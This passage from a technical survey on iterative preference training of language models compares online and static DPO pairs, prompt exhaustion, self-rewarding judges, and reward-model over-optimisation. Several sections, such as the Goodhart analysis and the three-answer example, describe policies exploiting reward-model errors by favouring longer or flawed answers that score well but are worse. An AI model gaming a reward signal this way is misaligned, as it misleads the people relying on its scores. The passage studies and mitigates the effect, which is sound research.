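Fresh pairs also worked better in their experiments. In the on-policy version, a small Pythia model trained with DPO for five rounds on summaries of Reddit posts, and a reward model labelled two new answers per prompt in each round. The static version made five passes over the first round's pairs. On average over five runs, the static model stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse, while the on-policy model did much better. However, the on-policy model also trained on five times as many different pairs. Training a third version on that many pairs from the starting model would show how much of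 the advantage came from using fresh pairs.

In general chat, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three on-policy rounds. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 32.0 to 39.8 after the first round, 43.2 after the second and 45.4 after the third, while three passes of static DPO reached 41.3. Kim and colleagues took only two answers per prompt and did not select pairs by margin, yet the score kept rising after the first round, so Yang and colleagues' finding that random pairs stop helping after one round does not always hold.

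### Five explanations for the online advantage

Tang and colleagues ran experiments to find out why online training does better. They used four datasets of human comparisons: OpenAI's summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side answers from Chatbot Arena. For each task, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels and used it to relabel all the pairs. They then treated its judgements as the ground truth.

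The static policy learned directly from the relabelled pairs. The online policy learned from its own answers, labelled by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs, so it had no additional information about the golden model's preferences. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the same IPO loss. The golden model then compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline policy, which had trained online against the golden model.

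With both static and online training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Its lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. Tuning can hardly explain this lead, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths for the static policy and only one configuration for the online policy.

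They then tested five explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees a wider range of answers | Static training on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little better than ordinary static training, except on the Arena data |
| The answers in the original pairs are too poor | Static training on pairs written by the finished online policy | Barely better than the starting model |
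| Static policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare accuracy at ordering pairs with win rate | Static policies are less accurate than a preference model, but accuracy hardly predicts win rate |
| A loss that contrasts two answers is at fault | Imitate the better answer of each pair instead | The gap remains, except on the Arena data |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly but does not close |

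The shuffling test is the most revealing. Tang and colleagues confirmed that static training on the online run's pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly. Shuffling the pairs removed nearly all of the online run's advantage on most tasks, even though the answers and labels stayed the same. A little shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from the very latest policy, which is consistent with semi-online training's use of slightly older answers. With the imitation loss, shuffled pairs worked about as well as the online run. Shuffled pairs also came closer to the online run with larger policies on two of the three tasks tested. How much the order matters therefore depends on the loss and perhaps on model size.

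Static policies ordered 60 to 70 per cent of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies ordered slightly under 50 per cent correctly but wrote better answers. An online policy is trained on answers that keep changing, so it never has to learn to order a fixed set.

No policy, online or static, could rank pairs of its own answers significantly better than chance. If the golden model's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, a policy at the optimum of its objective would rank every pair correctly. This suggests that the policies stopped improving well short of the best performance the KL penalty allows.

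A final set of experiments varied which models generated the answer pairs for static training. Training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model or a similar model. When both answers came from later online policies, training brought little improvement, regardless of how good the answers were or how much they differed.

This appears to contradict the coverage theory, because a finished online policy should be close to the target and its answers should therefore be excellent training data. But when both answers in every pair come from that policy, no pair compares a strong answer with the kind that the starting model writes. The loss can fall as probability moves among answers that the starting model seldom gives, without directly discouraging its usual ones. Tang and colleagues conjecture something similar: the theory assumes that the data include every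 possible answer with some probability, but a strong policy's answers cover only a small part of the range.

The coverage theory can't explain why shuffling the pairs matters, though, because it assumes that training finds the exact best fit to them, which doesn't depend on their order. A neural network takes one small step per batch, so the same pair can be useful at one point in training and useless at another. A policy learns little from two polished answers if it can't yet write anything like them, or from two clumsy answers if it no longer writes that way. To be useful, a pair seems to need an answer that the policy currently gives and a better one. Pairs collected from the starting model meet that condition early in training but gradually stop meeting it as the policy changes.

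These experiments used small models from an older family and artificial preferences. They measured peak performance in each regime, so they do not establish that static training plateaus. The results do show that a gap can arise without any difference in the original labels. The online policy had both fresh answers and a separate preference model to label them, so it is harder to tell which of the two produced the advantage.

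### Prompts that stop producing pairs

Renewing the answers does not help if the prompts have nothing left to teach. Suppose a prompt has a checkable answer and the policy gets it right with probability $p$. If the policy writes $K$ independent answers, they form a usable pair only when at least one is right and at least one is wrong. The probability of that is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

| Success rate $p$ | Usable pair with 8 answers | Usable pair with 64 answers |
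|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

With eight answers per prompt, 10,000 prompts give about 9,900 usable pairs per round at a success rate of 0.5, but about 770 at a success rate of 0.99. Training itself causes this decline, because every successful round moves more prompts towards a success rate of 1. Very hard prompts also give few pairs, because their success rates stay close to zero. A problem that the policy solves once in a thousand attempts gives a pair less than 1 per cent of the time.

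Sampling more answers helps, but each mistake takes more samples to find as the policy improves. On a prompt with a success rate of 0.99, the policy makes one mistake per 100 attempts on average. Training on that mistake can then help only a little, since removing every error on the prompt would raise its success rate by just one percentage point.

Losing the easy prompts matters because the training prompts are only a sample of the subject. A model can solve most of its training problems, consistently fail the rest and still have much to learn from problems of medium difficulty that the set doesn't contain. Online reinforcement learning with fixed prompts has the same problem, because GRPO also needs both right and wrong answers in a group.

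Open-ended prompts can nearly always yield a preference pair, because a reward model can nearly always rank one answer above another. But if the policy's answers become closer in quality, the ranking increasingly reflects the reward model's errors.

### New problems in every round

Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, ran into this limit when training iteratively on mathematics and programming. Their method, PFPO, needs no human-checked answers. For mathematics, it treats GPT-4o's answer as correct in the first round and the policy's own most frequent answer as correct in later rounds. The model then trains with a form of DPO that compares partial solutions as well as complete ones, scoring a partial solution by how often the policy finishes it correctly. After every round, the latest policy becomes the reference model.

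Jiao and colleagues trained Mathstral-7B on the same 300,000 problems in every round that used the policy's own labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, they split about 790,000 problems into five parts and used a new part each time. The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems that each model solved.

| Run | After supervised fine-tuning | GPT-4o labels | Own labels, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
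|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B, same problems | 61.4 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new problems | 53.8 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 57.4 | 57.8 |

With the same problems, the score stopped rising after the second round of self-labelling, and Jiao and colleagues ended the run. With new problems, it rose in all five rounds, by 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 points. The sampling error on a test of 5,000 problems is about 0.7 points, so no single round's gain is convincing. The total rise of 2.8 points is harder to attribute to chance, and accuracy also rose over the same rounds by 3.0 points on GSM8K and 2.2 points on a set of college problems.

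Jiao and colleagues give two reasons for the plateau. First, problems end up either too easy or still too hard to yield a correct solution, which leaves fewer of the moderately difficult ones that help most, as the formula for usable pairs predicts. Second, the labels stop improving. In programming, a majority vote among the policy's own solutions again determined the expected outputs of the test cases. The share of correct test cases rose from 62.7 to 66.8 per cent in the next round and then stayed there.

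However, accuracy on APPS, a programming benchmark, still rose from 18.0 to 19.1 per cent in the round where test-case quality stayed flat. Jiao and colleagues also added a new collection of problems in that round. The gain is small, and scores on two simpler programming benchmarks fell, so this is only weak evidence that new problems can compensate for labels that have stopped improving.

In the Mathstral run, the model was still improving on difficult problems one round before its overall score levelled off. Jiao and colleagues separately tested 1,580 MATH problems that the fine-tuned model got wrong even by majority vote over 16 attempts. Accuracy on these problems rose from 24.6 to 26.7 per cent between the first and second rounds of self-labelling, or by about 33 problems. Across the whole test, the model solved about 40 more problems in that round, so most of the net gain came from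 problems that had been hard at the start.

The two runs are not a controlled comparison of old and new problems, because they used different models and different sources of problems, and the Llama run used more than twice as many problems in total. Llama also started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve. Mathstral had already been trained on the larger collection before Jiao and colleagues' experiments, and they saw no gains when they tried that collection on the model. To isolate the effect of the prompts, they would have had to train one model twice from the same checkpoint, repeating the problems in one run and replacing them with an equal number of unseen problems in the other.

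## How does an imperfect reward model limit the gains?

When a policy trains against an imperfect reward model, its answers improve up to a point and then get worse. A larger reward model or more comparisons can raise that peak, but the returns diminish quickly. Generating new answer pairs every round doesn't remove the limit if the same reward model labels them. Retraining the reward model on new labels helps, though in the main experiment on this question most of the benefit came within three rounds.

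### From small errors to a decline

A reward model learns from a finite sample of comparisons, so it overrates some answers and underrates others. These errors roughly cancel out over randomly chosen answers. But training raises the probability of the answers that score highest, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The policy therefore writes more overrated answers than it did at the start.

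Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus random noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. True quality still rises with the score, but by a smaller amount.

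Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. The reward model learned from the starting model's answers, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. If the better answer in the comparisons was usually the longer one, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers even when they are already too long. Training then favours longer and longer answers, and the score rises while quality falls. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and expect it to be the main cause of the decline.

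### The curves and their peaks

To trace the decline, researchers need to know the true quality of answers at many points in training, and paying people to judge so many answers would cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs.

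They then optimised a policy against each smaller reward model in two ways: PPO without a KL penalty, and best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one, so the policy itself doesn't change.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. From 30,000 answers, the small model picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment measures only the errors that the smaller model adds.

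Averaged over many prompts, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve for each method. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the measurements. A larger $\alpha$ means faster gains, and a larger $\beta$ means the reward model's errors cancel them sooner. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which papers also call $\beta$.

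Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

As an illustration, let $\alpha$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.4 in the curve for reinforcement learning:

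| $d$ | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.48 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

Without a penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training time. In this example, training for almost three times the optimal time would lose nearly the whole gain.

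The best-of-$n$ curve is better supported. Gao and colleagues chose its form from results with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. The other curve can't be right at the very start of training, where it implies an infinite slope, but it fitted the later measurements well.

### What raises the peak

In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A small fall in $\beta$ has a large effect because $\beta$ is in the denominator of an exponent. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.48 to 10.3 and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09.

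A larger policy made much less difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The larger one gained less because it started from a higher score.

A KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score either. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty only limited how far the policy moved, much as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

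Training the reward models on more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score over a single pass, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the average gain can't exceed

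$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't help, and only more comparisons can.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by the time the dataset reaches about 10,000, and the other half takes the remaining 290,000. Another gain as large as either half would require increasing the total to about 15 million. A developer who only doubled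 the data might see no measurable gain and conclude that the method had reached its limit.

The curve fitted about as well when random errors changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, however, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which would mean that returns diminish somewhat more slowly. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, so the result includes the benefit of more varied prompts. They picked or reweighted answers from a fixed sample and didn't train a policy, so the formula still needs a test with reinforcement learning.

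### The same peak without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. For each size, they tried seven strengths of the KL penalty with each of three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which ignores a pair once the margin between its answers is large enough. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

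With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. Runs with a weak penalty typically peaked after a quarter of one pass over the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and then declined. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points because it comes from 256 prompts, but the pattern recurred across losses and appeared with a Gemma model trained on dialogue.

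The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ did about as well, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow Gao and colleagues' formula.

Model size mattered more here. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest declined less, and hardly at all with IPO. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites this result alongside Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size has little effect. The two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they enlarged the policy. In DPO the policy supplies its own implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

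Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the weakness described earlier, that the loss does not determine the probability of answers outside the pairs. The same weakness can appear when labels contradict each other. If two answers start out equally likely and the data contain one label in favour of each, the loss is lowest whenever the two remain equally likely, even if the policy almost always gives a third answer that no one has judged.

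Staying close to the starting model does not fully protect against this problem. Rashidinejad and Tian, who developed POWER-DL to address it, prove that DPO and several variants can fail even when the trained model diverges little from the starting one. In their example, the data cover the best answer well but a poor answer only thinly, and a single chance label favouring the poor answer can be enough to cause the failure. The resulting policy has at least a 10 per cent chance of falling more than 0.15 short of the best available one, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

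Correcting for length didn't solve it either. A length-regularised run in Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment had kept improving throughout, but when Rafailov and colleagues applied the same correction to summaries, the win rate still peaked and fell. At small divergences, it was lower than without the correction. Length is evidently only one of the features that DPO can exaggerate.

A developer can't tell from the training statistics when to stop. For a given model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ordering pairs had any clear relationship with the win rate, so the developer has to judge new answers from each checkpoint to find where the win rate peaks.

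### Why new pairs don't correct the reward model

In most of the iterative chat experiments described earlier, the policy wrote new answers every round, but the same reward model labelled them all. The new pairs show how that reward model scores the policy's latest answers, but give no evidence of whether those scores are right.

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer. The starting model gives an ordinary answer 94.9 per cent of the time, a good one 5 per cent and a flawed one 0.1 per cent. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. It could easily have missed the problem, because a training set of 200 pairs from the starting model has a 67 per cent chance of containing no flawed answer at all. If every round reaches its optimum, the KL penalty has a strength of 1 and the latest policy becomes the next reference model, training goes as follows:

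| Round | Good answer, % | Flawed answer, % | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 26.9 | 4.0 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 17.1 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 41.0 | 44.8 | 1.31 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 72.5 | 1.69 | −0.48 |

True quality rises for two rounds, barely changes in the third and then collapses, while the reward model's score rises throughout. By round three, about one answer in six is flawed, so the new pairs contain many flawed answers. The reward model scores them higher every time, and training on these pairs reinforces the mistake.

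Online reinforcement learning with the same reward model has the same problem, because a single run with one-third of the penalty has the same optimum as these first three rounds. In this example, only a new label from a source that detects the flaw would help.

### Retraining the reward model

The obvious remedy is to collect new labels on the latest policy's answers and retrain the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would predict if $k$ such rounds each covered a distance of $d/k$, the distances added up and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same:

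$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$. It also makes the peak $k$ times as high and moves it to $k$ times the distance. In the example with a peak of 1.79, four rounds would raise the peak to 7.17, with each round contributing equally. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds but left testing this to future work.

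In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. They trained reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters on labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which replaced human labellers. In each round, they collected new labels for 1,000 prompts, retrained the reward model and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

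In the first round, the true score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it ended below zero. After four rounds, every version that restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model kept a positive true score even at high divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score shrank with each round, and so did the improvement. For most versions, the gains were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

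Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but part of the advantage could come from having more data, since the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. A version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round, so labels on recent answers help even without a larger dataset. A reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting model would have shown how much additional data helps on its own.

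The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Continuing from the latest policy worked worst, and the average true score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. By then the policy had over-optimised and its answers had lost much of their variety, so a better reward model had little to correct. Starting from a mixture of earlier policies' parameters brought steady improvement, except in the runs that had deteriorated most.

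These results don't support the prediction that every round adds as much as the first, but they don't test it fairly. The prediction assumes that each round continues from the previous policy and ends before quality falls. Wolf and colleagues either reset the policy to its starting point or continued training it after its quality had peaked. Continuing from a policy stopped near its peak would be a better test, and their advice to stop early when continuing from an earlier policy is consistent with this.

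More recent proposals update the reward model during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model so that it can adapt as the policy changes, and reports less over-optimisation with little overhead. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves the reward model at every step, using groups of the policy's own answers. This second method is self-supervised, so it may make the scores more consistent, but it has no outside evidence for correcting a mistake like the one in the three-answer example.

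### Combining several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If their errors differ, an answer that one model overrates will probably get a lower score from another. The developer can average the scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), ensembles of reward models kept the policy close to its best score for 10,000 steps of PPO, even though a quarter of the labels were wrong. However, each reward model had only 44 million parameters, and the runs also used a small KL penalty. An experiment at that scale is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

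Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and did best when their members differed from the start of pretraining. But every member shared some errors, and a policy could still exploit those. In the three-answer example, five reward models could all miss the flaw and give the flawed answer a score of 2.

Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores worked no better than using the latest model alone. Averaging and taking the lowest score both worked much better with the larger models, and by the fourth round they came close to the results from pooling the comparisons. Pooling was still the most reliable choice, and it needs only one reward model while the policy trains.

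The evidence for both remedies comes from small models and labels supplied by another model. It shows that the remedies can delay or soften the decline over four rounds or 10,000 steps. How long the benefit would last for a large policy is unknown.

### A plateau or an interrupted decline?

Over-optimisation can look like a plateau because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. In the example with a peak of 1.79, the gain stays within about 6 per cent of the maximum from $d = 3$ to $d = 6$, while the KL divergence quadruples from 9 to 36. Few benchmarks could detect a change that small. If the run ends in this range, the published scores look level, although more training would make the model worse.

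A KL penalty can also create a real plateau at any point on the curve. If it holds the policy at $d = 3$, quality levels off at 1.68, and a weaker penalty would raise quality. A weaker penalty would lower quality if the policy were held at $d = 8$, where quality levels off at 1.35. The developer can tell which case applies by repeating the run with a different penalty.

Reporting only the best checkpoint also hides the decline, and developers need an independent measure of quality to choose that checkpoint. In the three-answer example, if they used the reward model that labelled the pairs, they would choose round five, the worst round.

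Plotting the reward model's score next to an independent score helps identify why gains stop. If the reward model's score rises while the independent score stays flat or falls, over-optimisation is the likely cause. If both stay flat, the penalty or a shortage of informative pairs is more likely. If both fall, as they did in Fu and Xue's run with swapped labels, training itself has gone wrong. In Nan and colleagues' six-round INPO run, benchmark scores rose and then dropped sharply. This fits over-optimisation only if the reward model's score kept rising in the later rounds.

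However, reward-model errors can't explain every early plateau, because the runs by Pang and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues levelled off without a learned reward model.

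## Can a model outgrow the judge that labels its answers?

A model can learn to write better answers than its judge could, because the judge only has to pick the better of two answers more often than not. Random labelling mistakes slow training but don't change what the model eventually learns. Consistent mistakes push the model towards worse answers, and it learns nothing from labels that are no better than chance. Labelling gets harder as the model improves and its answers become more alike. In several experiments where a model judged its own answers, the judgements stopped being useful within about four rounds.

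### Random mistakes and consistent mistakes

Suppose a labeller compares the same two answers many times and picks the better one with probability $q$, independently each time. If $m$ is the margin that the policy puts between the answers, the average DPO loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - q$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = q$, which means

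$$m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

In the closed-form optimum, this margin replaces the reward gap. One round therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer by $\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$. The table applies this to the earlier two-answer example, where the good answer starts at probability 0.2 and $\beta = 0.5$. The latest policy becomes the reference model after each round.

| Accuracy of the labels, $q$ | Good answer after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
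|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.953 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.7 | 0.576 | 0.881 | 0.976 |
| 0.55 | 0.272 | 0.358 | 0.455 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.021 |

Any label accuracy above one half eventually leads the model to the good answer. The good answer's probability passes 0.9 after one round when the labels are 90 per cent accurate, after three rounds at 70 per cent and after nine at 55 per cent.

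The calculation assumes unlimited labels. With 100 labels at 55 per cent accuracy, there is about a 13 per cent chance that the worse answer gets most of the labels. A real policy may also fit individual wrong labels instead of the average across all labels. That could explain why Fu and Xue's runs with 10 or 30 per cent of labels swapped got worse in the third round, although the calculation predicts slower but continued gains.

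A judge model often gives the same verdict every time, right or wrong. Suppose it always picks the better answer on 70 per cent of prompts and the worse one on the rest. Each further round of training makes the worse answer more common on the misjudged prompts, so the share of better answers levels off at 70 per cent instead of approaching 100.

As with benchmark judges, repeating the judgement reduces only random mistakes. If a single verdict is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of five would be right 84 per cent of the time if the mistakes were random, but still only 70 per cent if the judge repeated the same mistakes each time. A general bias, such as a preference for long answers, can do even more damage, because a model that learns the preference on some prompts will apply it to others.

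### When the answers become hard to tell apart

As a policy improves, the labels can become less accurate even if the labeller doesn't change. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller picks the better answer 88 per cent of the time when the quality gap is 2, but only 55 per cent of the time when it is 0.2. A policy that has learned to avoid its worst answers produces fewer pairs with a large gap.

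The errors that survive training tend to be the ones the labeller misses. Suppose 20 of a policy's 100 answers contain an error that the labeller always spots, and another 10 contain one that it never notices. If the labeller guesses when it can't see the flaw, it will prefer a sound answer to a flawed one 83 per cent of the time. Once training has removed 18 of the errors it can spot, that falls to 58 per cent.

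Labellers may not be very accurate to begin with. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about 65 per cent of the time. This doesn't directly measure GPT-4's accuracy, because the annotators make mistakes too. If GPT-4 and the annotators erred independently and equally often, 65 per cent agreement would mean that each was right about 77 per cent of the time. If they shared a bias, they could agree just as often and both be less accurate.

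That estimate predates current judges, which are probably better. But the estimate averages over easy and hard pairs, and the hard ones matter most late in training. Stronger judges also often label answers from stronger policies, so better judges don't necessarily make the comparisons easier.

### Models that grade themselves

If a fixed judge falls behind the policy, one remedy is to use a judge that improves with it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and judge. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times, on a 0-to-5 scale that covered relevance, completeness, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair for DPO,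 and the trained model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9 per cent after fine-tuning to 15.4 after the first DPO round and 20.4 after the second. In a direct comparison, the second-round model beat the first-round model 47.7 per cent of the time, lost 12.5 per cent and tied the rest. The model was still improving in the second round, but two rounds are too few to show where the gains level off, and the second used almost twice as many pairs as the first.

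Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became a better judge over the rounds, though they expected this improvement to level off in practice. The win rate did not improve on mathematics and logical reasoning. They take this as a sign that training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

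Despite its name, the method relied on two other models. Claude 2 compared checkpoints during training to help decide when each round should stop, and another model wrote the new prompts.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that self-rewarding levels off because it trains the model to answer but not to judge. Its method adds a third role, the meta-judge. The model grades each answer 11 times, picks the answer whose grades vary most, and, as meta-judge, compares its judgements of that answer. DPO then trains the model on the best and worst judgements as well as on pairs of answers.

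The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran for four rounds, with 5,000 prompts per round. Both methods in the table used the same length correction. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and both methods started at 25.5 per cent.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-rewarding | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

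Self-rewarding gained only 0.6 points in the fourth round, while meta-rewarding gained 4.0. This fits the argument that a poor judge causes the plateau, but the evidence is weak. The sampling error on one of these scores is about 1.7 points, and the two methods were almost level after round three. The meta-judge supplied training data only in the first two rounds, so any benefit in the fourth would have to come from judging skills the model learned earlier.

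The experiment averaged several grades for each answer to reduce random error. In early trials, using more than 11 grades did not improve agreement with human judgements, so the remaining errors were probably consistent. One of these was a preference for longer answers. To correct it, the researchers chose the shortest answer among those with similarly high grades as the winner and the longest among those with similarly low grades as the loser.

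The meta-judge preferred longer judgements too. Judging its own judgements had not corrected the model's bias towards length, so the researchers, who already knew about the bias, had to filter those pairs as well.

### How much is a verdict worth?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, devised a way to measure a judge's usefulness separately from the effects of training. One model, the generator, writes many answers, and another, the verifier, accepts or rejects each one. The generation-verification gap is the difference in average quality between the accepted answers and all the answers:

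$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the generator, $g$ is the verifier, $f_g$ is the generator's distribution after filtering by the verifier, and $J$ is average quality. If training reproduced the filtered distribution exactly, the gap would equal the gain in average quality from that round. In self-improvement, the same model is both generator and verifier.

For example, Qwen-1.5 7B solved 53.2 per cent of GSM8K problems on average over 128 attempts per problem. Among the solutions it accepted after writing out a justification, 57.2 per cent were correct, about 4 points higher.

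When Song and colleagues held the verifier fixed and used stronger generators, the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy shrank. They attribute this to errors that are harder to detect, but part of the reason is that a more accurate generator has less room for improvement. For example, if a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones, filtering raises a generator's accuracy from 50 to 64 per cent, but from 95 to only 97 per cent. Song and colleagues therefore also measure the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement, and in this example that share rises from 29 to 43 per cent.

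They then ran self-improvement for several rounds on GSM8K, with Qwen-1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. A lack of room for improvement can't explain this. The first round of filtering raised the 7-billion-parameter model's odds of a correct answer by 18 per cent, and if every round had done the same, the fourth would still have added more than 3 percentage points to its accuracy.

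A gap of zero can mean that the verifier can no longer identify good answers, or that the generator's answers have become too similar for filtering to matter. Song and colleagues found evidence that the answers had become less varied. Over the rounds, the number of problems the model solved rose when it had only a few attempts at each, but fell when it had many. Apparently, the model had come to repeat wrong answers to some problems because the verifier kept accepting them.

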